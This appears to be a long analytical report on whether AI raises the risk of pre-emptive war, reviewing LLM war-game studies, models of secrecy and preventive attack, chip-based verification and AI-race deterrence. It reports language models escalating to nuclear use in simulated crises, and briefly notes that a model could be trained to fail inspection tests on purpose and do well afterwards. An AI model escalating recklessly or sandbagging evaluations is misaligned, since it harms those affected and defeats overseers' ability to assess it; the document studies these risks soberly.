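Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once, in the first-strike scenario. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but both times it had chosen a less severe action that simulated accidents then escalated.

None of the models chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, but the game's rules may explain much of it. Each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead won the game at once. A side that made a concession therefore lost territory unless its opponent made one too.

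The rules also left out much of what deters a first strike. Both sides lost everything only if they launched all-out attacks in the same turn. A side that launched one alone could win immediately, before the other had a turn to retaliate. Although both states had nuclear weapons, neither could count on a second strike, so frequent escalation under these rules is weak evidence of how the same models would act if they expected retaliation.

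### The effect of deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline that the players knew of, apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a limit of 12, 15 or 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the one with more territory won. GPT-5.2 changed most between the two kinds of game. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. It lost every game it played against another model when there was no deadline, but won three-quarters of its matches when there was one.

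GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn of the contest for minerals. It wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Half of the games with deadlines ended within two turns of the limit.

Payne acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the stories that came with them. The scenarios with deadlines were also the ones that warned of a nuclear attack, the overthrow of the government or the total loss of vital minerals. A cleaner test would run each scenario with and without a time limit.

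The models also had as long to work out each move in the games with deadlines as in the others. A limit on turns resembles a closing window of opportunity more than a shortage of time to check a radar screen. The result suggests that a model may drop its restraint when it is about to lose for good. The experiment did not test whether a model would make more mistakes under time pressure.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) better isolated the effect of knowing when the game will end. In 320 games, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google repeatedly chose whether to attack, and any attack ended the game. When two players did not know how long the game would last, 65 per cent of games ended in war. When they knew it would last ten rounds, every game did. The standard explanation is that players have no reason to hold back in the last round, so they have none in the round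 before it, and so on back to the start. But the game was a prisoner's dilemma, so it does not show whether models that preferred peace would attack out of fear.

Letting the players send messages cut the share of wars to 42.5 per cent, but reassurance from the messages probably explains little of the drop. Nearly all of the remaining wars began in the first round, before either side could read a message. The models may have been more willing to hold back at first because they knew they would be able to talk.

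### When the instructions recommend a first strike

Payne's first-strike scenario looks like the most direct test of pre-emption. The models on both sides receive a briefing that their opponent is preparing a massive nuclear attack and may launch within hours. According to the briefing, the side that strikes first "will likely survive and dominate", while the side that hesitates faces annihilation. It ends with the warning that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction".

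A player who believed all this should attack. Under the rule in the previous section, a government that gave its strike a 70 per cent chance of success should attack if it was more than about 31 per cent sure that its rival would. The briefing presents the rival's attack as almost certain. Gemini's choice of all-out war on the fourth turn therefore shows that it acted on the briefing, but is weak evidence that it would start a war over an ambiguous warning.

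Restraint under this briefing is more informative. Claude opened one such game by returning its forces to their positions before the crisis. It noted that another part of its instructions described the intelligence as only moderately reliable, and that acting on it could cause the war it was trying to prevent. Later it described the security dilemma, writing that both sides might be mistaking each other's defensive preparations for a first strike. But Claude's restraint did not last, and it gradually escalated and won.

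The scenario also skips the process that interested Schelling, in which each side works out for itself how frightened the other is, because the briefing supplies the fear. A better test would vary how reliable the intelligence is and how much advantage there is in striking first, and measure whether the models attacked only once the risk justified it or sooner.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, come closer to such a test. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and collected some 380,000 answers. They tested the escalation scenarios with and without sentences describing a threat to the state's survival and raising a nuclear strike as an option. The added sentences made three of the models choose nuclear threats or nuclear use more often, by between 4 and 8 percentage points, but did not make cautious models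 reckless. They had no statistically significant effect on the other five.

### Earlier and later war games

The best-known earlier study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each game, copies of one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing among 27 actions from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models from three starting points (a neutral situation, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

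All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and tended to build up their armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear attack. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7 per cent for a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, but companies do not normally sell models in that state.

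Rivera and colleagues also found what they call first-strike reasoning. In their main example, GPT-3.5 ordered a full nuclear attack. The reasons in its output were a rival's acquisition of nuclear weapons and the goal of establishing GPT-3.5's own dominance. That motive is preventive, since the output did not mention an expected attack by the rival in the near future.

Later results depend heavily on the design of the game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI models play two nuclear powers in a border dispute, setting their own goals and describing their own moves. The models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear war broke out only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The results show that models can avoid nuclear war in a simulated crisis when the game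 does not require anyone to win, but the researchers ran each version too few times to show that goals matter more than training.

Jensen and colleagues found that every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation. Payne's figure of 95 per cent is much higher partly because it counts whole games, each with many chances to use a weapon. If each player had a 2 per cent chance of using one each turn, nearly half of all 16-turn games would include nuclear use. The rewards for escalation in Payne's game may help to explain the large gap that remains.

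### Comparisons with human players

A high rate of escalation would be more worrying if people playing the same game were more restrained. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three OpenAI models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The models chose about half of the 21 possible actions as often as the experts did. They were more aggressive only in some choices, although Payne describes the study as finding them significantly more aggressive. Two of the models were more likely than the experts to use a new AI weapon for targeting, but all three were also more likely to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, which rules out pre-emption.

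*Artificial Instinct*, a report from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, found that human players in another simulated Taiwan crisis consistently raised the stakes while the AI played defensively. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in four simulations of real crises. The models' choices were close to the humans' at first but diverged in later rounds, and the models' explanations mostly stressed stability and cooperation. These comparisons do not support a general claim that language models are more warlike than people, but none of them repeated Payne's game with human players under the same rules.

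### What war games cannot show about systems in use

A model's answers can change for reasons that should not matter to a government. When Jensen and colleagues asked each question about escalation five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a fictional crisis in different languages. According to Jensen and colleagues, some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Armed forces would also add their own instructions, documents and software, so a test of the basic model may not predict what the finished system will do.

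Such instability is a good reason to keep language models away from important decisions, but it also makes their behaviour in games a poor basis for predicting the next crisis. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that war games played by language models can expose faults in systems that might influence decisions, but cannot show that those systems are safe. If a language model also decides what happens after each move, as in Rivera and colleagues' study, its mistakes become facts in the simulated world.

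The games also leave out most of the ways AI could contribute to a false alarm. A system that picks out missiles in satellite data does a very different job from a chatbot playing a president. In Payne's game the models made the final choice, whereas the nuclear powers say that people will make it. Jensen and colleagues asked models only for recommendations and did not test how officials would act on them. To learn whether AI advice makes officials' decisions more dangerous, researchers would need to give officers real and false warnings under time pressure, provide a machine's assessment to only some of the officers, and compare how often each group was wrong.

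## Whether secrecy about AI raises the risk

A government can test its own AI systems in war games, but it can rarely test its rival's. It may not know how capable those systems are, what its rival wants them for or how they would respond in a crisis. This uncertainty can make a first strike more or less likely, depending on what the rival is hiding.

### Four kinds of opacity

Hiding the location of forces usually makes a crisis calmer, because it protects a second-strike force. The enemy still needs to know that the force exists for it to deter them. AI that revealed where missile submarines were would reduce secrecy but increase the danger.

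Hiding the level of a capability can raise or lower the risk of attack. A rival that cannot tell how far a weapons programme has progressed may assume the worst and attack, or may delay a decision until it is too late to stop the programme.

Governments cannot display their intentions as they can a missile. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, private doubts about motives were enough to make peaceful governments arm. But such doubts can also make a rival wait, as Betts argued.

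A force's rules for when to fire are the hardest to show, as Schelling found with warning systems. With AI, even the owner may not know how the system would behave in an untested crisis, so complete honesty would not remove the doubt. Publishing the rules could also help an enemy exploit them. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that if a weapon can fire only after it detects an attack, an enemy might disguise the attack to keep the weapon locked.

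### Hidden programmes and preventive war

The best-developed models of secrecy and war concern preventive war, not pre-emption.

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro consider a state that could build a weapon in secret. If its rival could see the decision to build, a threat to attack the programme would be enough to prevent it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman summarise the result as showing that arming, or a war to prevent it, can occur only if one side can hide its choice to arm.

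A simplified example shows why. Suppose a new weapon would shift 10 units of value from A to B, and B would use up 3 units building it. An attack would stop the programme, and each side would lose 2 units. A has an even chance of detecting a programme and always attacks if it does. If A never attacked without evidence, B would gain by building, because it would get 10 units half the time and lose 2 half the time. That averages to a gain of 4, which is more than the 3 units used in building. But if B always built, A would do better to attack every time, and then B would not build.

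In the only equilibrium, each side randomises its choice. B builds a programme one time in three. When A has found nothing, there is still a 20 per cent chance that a programme exists. At that probability, waiting and attacking are equally bad for A, and it attacks one time in four. Four out of five of these attacks hit a country with no programme.

Slightly better intelligence would prevent all of this. If A could detect 60 per cent of programmes, B would gain only 2.8 on average from building, which is less than the cost, and A would have no reason to attack. Lowering the cost of attacks makes mistakes more common, which is a reason to worry about AI that lowers the cost of sabotage. If an attack cost A 1 instead of 2, a 10 per cent suspicion would be enough to justify one, and nine out of ten attacks without evidence would hit an innocent target.

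Iraq before the 2003 invasion resembles the innocent target, although its leaders hoped to resume their weapons programmes once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996. American intelligence agencies still concluded in 2002, almost entirely from presumption, that the programmes were continuing. Iraq had hidden so much before that nobody took the lack of evidence as reassurance.

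In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) reach a different result because they study a programme that everyone knows about but whose progress is hard to see. In their model, A already has the weapon, and B has some chance each year of getting it. A will fight to protect its monopoly only if its loss of power would be larger than both sides' combined losses from war and is likely to come soon.

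Suppose that A has a weapon that B is trying to develop. A would have an 85 per cent chance of winning a war while it alone had the weapon, and a 50 per cent chance once both had it. War would cost each side a tenth of the disputed benefits every year from then on, and each side values next year's benefits at 90 per cent of this year's. In Bas and Coe's model, A then attacks only if B's chance of getting the weapon in the coming year is more than about 19 per cent.

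Now suppose that B will succeed within the next ten years, with each year equally likely. If A can follow B's progress, it waits until B is about to succeed and then attacks, so B never gets the weapon. If A can see nothing, it has to rely on the odds. The chance that B will succeed in the coming year, if it has not already done so, starts at 10 per cent and first passes 19 per cent in the sixth year. A therefore waits five years, which gives B an even chance of finishing first and avoiding war.

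Bas and Coe think the United States may have put off a decision about preventive war in the 1940s because it thought it had years to decide. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to test an atomic bomb by about 1953, but the test came in 1949. They accept that the cost of such a war, or moral objections to it, could also explain why the United States did not attack.

Secrecy therefore raises the risk of war when it leaves a rival unsure whether a programme exists, but can lower that risk when it hides only how close a known programme is to success. Governments already know that their rivals are developing AI, so Bas and Coe's model fits the general competition over AI better. Debs and Monteiro's model fits a suspected secret project, such as an undeclared data centre that trains AI for cyberattacks.

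A government cannot settle these doubts just by reporting its progress. In Bas and Coe's model, the state developing the weapon would say that work was going slowly whatever the truth, so its rival ignores the message. Inspections are more believable, but while they can prevent an attack if they show that progress is slow, they can provoke one if they show that the weapon is nearly ready.

### From prevention to pre-emption

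Neither model includes the fear of an imminent attack, so neither shows that secrecy leads to pre-emptive war. But a state with a threatening programme may expect a preventive attack and strike first to avoid it. Bas and Coe draw on research suggesting that Israel did this in 1967, because it saw the Egyptian army's move into the Sinai as preparation for an attack on its nuclear reactor at Dimona. Historians dispute this claim, and the vulnerable airfields can explain Israel's haste without it.

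Here too, finding no sign of an attack is only weak reassurance. An army has to move troops and fuel before it invades, so a government that sees no such movement can relax a little. A cyberattack may need no visible preparation, so a government that feared one would learn little from seeing no activity at the border.

Secrecy about capability does most of its harm to crisis stability if it leaves each side unsure whether its own forces would survive.

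### Why AI is hard to inspect

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies to see which ones states manage to limit by agreement. They asked how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so states can accept close inspection without revealing much else. Warships belong to a large industry but are easy to recognise. Drones and cyber weapons are hard to distinguish from civilian technology and widely used, which puts them in what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where almost no agreements exist.

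Much AI software seems to belong there too, though the machines that train it are easier to see. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that a large training run needs thousands of advanced chips, a great deal of power and a supply chain that depends on a few companies. But the same cluster of chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and weapons designers. The amount of computing is also an unreliable guide to capability, because better algorithms achieve more with the same chips and some models improve when given more computing time after training.

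A model's owner can copy it as easily as any other file. An inspector who finds a forbidden training run after it has ended may be too late, because copies may already be elsewhere. The owner can also alter a copy, so testing one copy proves little about another. Patell and Guest observe that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests.

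Even an inspector's test of a model may be misleading. Developers cannot yet make models refuse forbidden requests reliably, and users keep finding ways around the restrictions. A state could also train a model to do badly on the test and well afterwards.

### How inspection can expose targets

More access would solve some of these problems, but it could also help an attacker. Coe and Vaynman argue that this trade-off is the main reason arms control is rare. An agreement needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side learns how to win a war. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions. In the earlier example, A needed to detect about 60 per cent of programmes. If inspections that thorough would also show A how to get past B's air defences, B would refuse them, and the two sides would go back to guessing.

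A state with no violations to hide might still obstruct inspectors because it fears that what they learn will be used against it. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed inspectors because it believed that the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars for fear of revealing its military weaknesses. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside the other's territory.

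Daley expects the same trouble with AI. Records of how a country uses its chips could reveal how fast it can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Better analysis would catch more cheating but also extract more secrets, including from records that a rival had stored for years. Each side would then want to release less, which would leave the other less certain and more inclined to ask for greater access. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspection.

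How much this matters for pre-emption depends on what the inspectors see. A list of data centres would help a saboteur, but it would not show where the submarines are. The list would be more dangerous if those data centres also ran the systems that carry orders to retaliate.

### Checks built into the chips

One way to reveal less is to build the inspection into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip, or a group of them, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. This processor can read everything that goes in and out of the AI chip, and it signs statements about that activity with a secret key. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, a separate mechanism erases the key and can also destroy the chip.

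The processors can combine their records into a single statement, for example that a model took less than an agreed amount of computing to train, without revealing the exact figure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion study, explains that sensitive data can stay on the device because the checks run there. States could also programme the processors to enforce rules, such as a ban on large unlicensed training runs.

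Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe what rivals might verify in this way. The main possibilities and their limits are:

| What a rival could verify | What it would require | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing went into a model | Protected chips throughout the training run | Better algorithms, and training on other chips |
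| How a model scored on a test of dangerous abilities | A test that a model cannot fail on purpose | Abilities that nobody thought to test |
| Roughly where a chip is | Regular contact with trusted landmarks | Chips that nobody registered |
| Limits on how a drone behaves | Protected chips inside the weapon | A replacement chip fitted when war begins |

The system would still need a lot of ordinary inspection. Aarne and Petrie recommend a register of chips, factories and data centres, random visits to them, and foreign observers where the protected chips are made. If rival blocs did not trust each other's designs, each could supply its own version of the key parts, which might raise the added cost from, say, 5 per cent to 10 per cent of a chip's price.

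Inspectors could also take finished devices apart. If they examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 tampered devices, but only about a 10 per cent chance if there were 100. That may be enough to stop a state from secretly training a large model, which takes many chips. It would work less well against theft, because one compromised device may be enough to get a finished model out.

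Aarne and Petrie concede that it would be very hard to prove that a government has no secret data centre. They would rely partly on intelligence agencies to look for one, and they expect that little computing power would remain unaccounted for. The technology may also take several years to develop, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to be less secure.

Even a perfect verification chip would mostly provide evidence about capability. It could show that a model was small or had passed a test, but not why a government wanted it. A state could also stop providing evidence at any time. That would at least warn its rival, but in a crisis the rival might take the silence as a sign of attack.

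### Promises of restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure rivals about its intentions if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all of them. They want to keep rivals who fear for their survival from starting a preventive war. Reassurance is difficult because an aggressive government would make the same promises as a peaceful one while it waited for the advantage.

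Spending money does not show good faith, because an aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding an early war and would spend it too. A promise is credible only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain. If domination were worth 100 to an aggressive government, a loss of reputation worth 20 would not stop it. A dominant country might also stop caring what others thought, and its next leaders might not share the intentions of those who made the promise.

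Some of Patell and Guest's proposals could begin soon. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Rivals could read these documents, but could not be sure that the models followed them or that the armed forces used the same versions. Congress could also tighten its control over first strikes and covert action. Rivals could see this change in the law, but its wording would matter. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that lasted more than a week and were carried out by members of the armed forces, so it might not have covered a quick attack by AI. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm rivals, who might conclude that such weapons were nearly ready.

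A more ambitious proposal is to keep many American AI chips in another country, where the United States could use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promises. Rivals could check that the chips were there, but they could not know whether losing them would still matter to the United States if AI had made it far richer, or whether it would take them back by force.

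The proposal that bears most directly on pre-emption is the "active shield", a weapon built so that it can fire only after its owner has been attacked. If both sides had only such weapons, neither would have to fear a first strike. But each would have to verify that the other had no ordinary weapons in reserve and could not unlock its shields by faking an attack. A simpler lock that disabled a missile inside a rival's airspace would be easier to trust, because it would depend only on the missile's location and not on who had started the war. But it would also prevent the missile from retaliating there, so a nuclear power could hardly accept it for its second-strike force.

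Patell and Guest think partial reassurance can be enough. Rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use it against them. In the earlier example, A had reason to attack without evidence only if it put the chance of a hidden programme at 20 per cent or more. Measures that lowered its estimate to 15 per cent would remove that reason, even though A would still be quite suspicious.

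## Whether a race to superintelligence would lead to a first strike

A government that expects superintelligence to give a rival a decisive strategic advantage may attack before the rival builds it. By the definitions that Levy and RAND use, such an attack is usually preventive, because no attack by the rival is imminent, though writers on AI often call it "preemptive".

### How prevention could turn into pre-emption

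Suppose country A is a year away from building a superintelligence. If country B destroys A's data centres now, the attack is preventive, like Israel's bombing of Osirak. If A has finished the system and B believes that A will use it within days to disable B's missiles, an attack by B is pre-emptive. A might also pre-empt B by striking its missiles and airfields, if A learns that B is about to bomb its data centres.

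A preventive plan can therefore give its target a motive to pre-empt. If B is planning the attack and suspects that A has found out, B has a reason to attack sooner, and A has a reason to expect that. Both are then in much the same position as Schelling's burglar and householder, although their conflict began with a forecast about technology.

Very fast progress in AI would leave less time to avoid this. Rendall and colleagues discuss a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. A government that would normally have years to consider a preventive attack might have only weeks, and little chance to find out what its rival intended. But a rival that is about to finish a weapon is not necessarily about to use it. B would be under pressure because its chance to attack was running out, as Israel's was at Osirak.

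AI projects also differ from the exposed bombers of the 1950s, which a commander could launch before an attack destroyed them. A government cannot retaliate with a half-trained model. Destroying B's data centres would not protect A's, because B would use missiles or hackers to attack them. A would do better to keep copies of its work in several places. But once a system becomes useful as a weapon, a government that expects to lose it soon may use it while it still can.

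### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that the threat of preventive attack could keep the peace. A state that bids for sole control of superintelligence endangers its rivals, because it might dominate them if it can control the system, and the system might harm everyone if it can't. The rivals will therefore sabotage the project, and a state that foresees this has little reason to make the bid. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It argues that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

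The possible attacks form a ladder of escalation, with a wider war at the top. A state might begin by spying on a project, and then have insiders or hackers quietly corrupt its training. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling system, and after that fire missiles at the building, though Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

MAIM is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that MAIM does not rest mainly on retaliation. A saboteur has to act before its rival succeeds, on whatever evidence it has at the time. MAIM therefore brings back the need to judge early, which second-strike forces had largely removed.

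A government's evidence that a rival is seeking dominance may be poor. Suppose 5 of every 100 large AI projects are secret bids for dominance. A spy agency recognises 80 per cent of these, but also mistakes 10 per cent of the innocent projects for such bids. It would raise four correct alarms and nine or ten false ones, so a government that attacked at every alarm would hit a harmless project about 70 per cent of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so they would not have to rely on spies alone. AI inspectors might one day examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it broke the rules, though they could still miss a secret data centre.

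The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, accepts this picture of the rivalry but doubts that the rivalry would be stable. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the red lines are unclear and that states could not monitor them. A missile launch is a distinct event, whereas AI systems improve gradually, often for commercial reasons. A state that does not know which improvement will provoke an attack cannot be sure of avoiding one. MIRI also questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress, and the threat of sabotage would deter nobody if it could not.

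Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave ordinary commercial AI alone and target only dangerous projects, but states would still have to agree on where the line is. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that powerful states would not stay passive. They argue that the impulse to sabotage will exist whatever anyone recommends, and that the right precautions could turn it into deterrence. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the proposal creates the danger, but it does not show that the threats would work, since a state may be strongly tempted to sabotage a project and still be unable to stop it.

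Some measures that make sabotage less likely to cause a war also make it a weaker deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend better cyberattacks, so that states need not use missiles, and data centres far from cities, so that a missile strike would kill fewer people. They note that training often goes wrong by itself, which would help to hide an attack. But a government that mistakes sabotage for a software fault will restart the training. If it recognises the attack, it may retaliate, or wonder whether this is the start of a much larger attack in which the same hackers will disable its warning systems.

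### Why the case for racing is also a case for attacking

Some Americans want their country to build superintelligence before China does. Their case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments know this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and points out that they also give China a strong reason to stop an American project by force.

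An all-out nuclear war would be as bad for the attacker as losing the race. Katzke and Futerman think an attacker might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or a few tactical nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories. They cite a war game about the race in which players who had fallen behind regularly turned to military conflict. Players don't suffer the consequences of a war, so the game is weak evidence of how often governments would do the same.

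On these assumptions, Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and there would be no need to beat them. The project might stay secret, but this seems unlikely because it would need so much electricity and so many chips and researchers. Or rivals might expect to win, which requires a race so close that nobody can slow down for safety without falling behind. Better security would not solve the problem, because rivals who could no longer keep up by stealing the technology would have more reason to attack.

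This argument works best against people who want to race only for safety. A government that wanted dominance for its own sake could have a reason to race against rivals who had not yet taken superintelligence seriously. The argument also depends on the advantage being decisive. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, governments have less reason to race or to attack.

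Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, and illustrate it with these values:

| | B races | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **A holds back** | 0, 2 | 10, 10 |

With these numbers, A should race only if it is more than 89 per cent sure that B will. The threshold is this high because winning alone is worth only 2. Katzke and Futerman argue that the winner might lose control of its system, or that the few people in charge of it might overthrow their own government. A leader who took those dangers less seriously might value winning alone at 9. The game would still be a stag hunt, but A would now race if it thought B more likely than not to race.

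### Whether nuclear powers would take the risk

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would go to war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not end a rival's programme, and missiles would have to hit data centres in a nuclear-armed country, since the leading AI powers are the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop an activity that looks harmless. They cite sceptics including Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Past cases give these doubts some support. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons when Israel struck the Osirak reactor and Iran, and the United States never carried out the attacks on the Soviet Union and China that some of its officials considered.

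But Rendall and colleagues also think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI was visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

Visible progress matters so much because it can sharply raise the risk of nuclear war that a government should accept to stop its rival. Suppose a government regards domination by its rival and nuclear war as equally bad, and thinks an attack has an 80 per cent chance of ending the rival's programme. If it puts the chance of domination at 20 per cent, it should attack only if the risk of nuclear war is below about 17 per cent. If new evidence raises the chance of domination to 60 per cent, that limit rises to about 55 per cent. Many governments would consider nuclear war much worse than domination, which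 would lower both limits.

The Cuban example supports only part of this. President Kennedy accepted a risk of war, but he chose a naval blockade over an air strike and ended the crisis with a deal. The crisis is better evidence that a nuclear power would make dangerous threats over AI than that it would strike first.

Disbelief in superintelligence may not restrain leaders for much longer. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's remark in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" However, a leader can believe that winning at AI brings wealth and influence without expecting a rival's AI to disarm their country.

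A race could also cause a war without anyone deciding to attack a data centre. Taiwan, which China claims, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. They add that a secret cyberattack might weaken one side's defences without its knowledge. Both sides could then enter a confrontation expecting to win, and the sabotage would have led to war through overconfidence rather than fear of a first strike.

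### The "suicide region"

Fear of a rival could also lead a government to use an AI system that it knew to be unsafe. Katzke and Futerman imagine American leaders who believe they have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence if they go ahead, and that China has a 20 per cent chance of building one if they hold back. Because these leaders consider the two outcomes equally disastrous, going ahead seems to them the smaller risk.

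*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* turns this choice into a general model and compares it with a nuclear first strike. The paper uses "preemption" in the economist's sense of acting before a competitor does. The government in its model deploys an AI system that will make it dominant if the system works safely, but it does not attack anyone.

In the nuclear case, the prize that would justify a strike rises with the damage that retaliation would do. In the AI race, let π be the chance that a system works safely, *D* the damage to everyone if it does not, and *I* the cost of deploying it. If the winner takes the whole prize, deploying first is worth

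π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

If the government waits, its rival deploys instead. The government then gets none of the prize but suffers the same damage if the rival's system fails, so waiting is worth

−(1 − π)*D*

The damage appears in both expressions and cancels. The government should deploy if

*V* > *I*/π

With a cost of 1 and damage of 100 in each case, the thresholds compare as follows:

| Chance of success | Prize needed for a nuclear first strike | Prize needed to deploy AI first |
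|---|---|---|
| 50% | 102 | 2 |
| 90% | 12 | 1.1 |

Suppose the prize is 50 and each system has an even chance of working safely. Deploying first is worth −26 on average, so a government with no rival would not deploy. But waiting for the rival to deploy is worth −50, so both governments hurry to deploy first, even though each expects to end up worse off than if neither did. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region".

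A larger possible disaster widens the region but does not discourage anyone from racing. For the same reason, the paper predicts that a limited AI accident would not slow the race. A government that thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If its own system had a 60 per cent chance of working safely and its rival's had 50 per cent, deploying first would lower the chance of disaster from 50 to 40 per cent, so it would have a reason to do so even if the prize were worth nothing.

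The contrast with nuclear weapons owes a good deal to what the model assumes about the rival. A government that holds back from a nuclear strike is safe, whereas one that holds back in the AI race is certain that its rival will deploy. Let *q* be the chance that the rival deploys if the government waits. The condition for deploying first becomes

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − π)*D*) / π

If the system has an even chance of being safe, the prize must exceed 102 when the rival is certain to hold back, 52 when the rival has an even chance of deploying, and 2 when the rival is certain to deploy. Schelling's models imply that fear of the rival would also lower the threshold for a nuclear strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* defends its assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, and notes that cooperation is possible in another model, where governments can choose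 before the race begins.

The model also assumes that the loser cannot retaliate. But a state about to lose its independence might still have missile submarines at sea, and the winner's new system might need months to find them. Suppose that deploying a safe system had a 20 per cent chance of provoking a nuclear attack causing damage of 100. With an even chance that the system works, the prize would have to exceed 22 instead of 2. If retaliation were certain, the threshold would be 102, the same as for the nuclear strike. The loser might also attack before the deployment. The model leaves out this option, which MAIM depends on.

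As in Bas and Coe's model, inspection would calm this race while success was far off but could speed it up near the end. According to the paper, a side about to lose might then deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. That side could have a similar reason to attack.

One of the paper's remedies is a treaty that guarantees the loser part of the prize. The share would have to be large. With an even chance of a safe system, a quarter of the prize would raise the threshold only from 2 to 4, and closing the suicide region would take about 49.5 per cent. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage could also break the treaty.

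### When it pays to pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two states that sufficiently fear losing control of superintelligence will each want to pause out of self-interest. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent risk of losing control of its system. A state that pauses makes its system safe, which slows the state down, but it may still win. If two equal states make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. In the paper's main example, a state that races while its equal pauses has an 82 per cent chance of winning.

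The cost of disaster affects a state's choice here because pausing makes a disaster less likely. A state that pauses and still wins has kept everyone safe. In the suicide-region model, that cost cancels out because a state that waits only lets its rival take the same gamble.

If a safe win is worth 1, the paper's formulas give these thresholds for equal states:

| Chance of winning by racing alone | Loser's share of the prize | A joint pause can hold if disaster costs at least | Each pauses whatever the other does if disaster costs at least |
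|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | None | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 82% | 30% | 0.8 | 5.9 |
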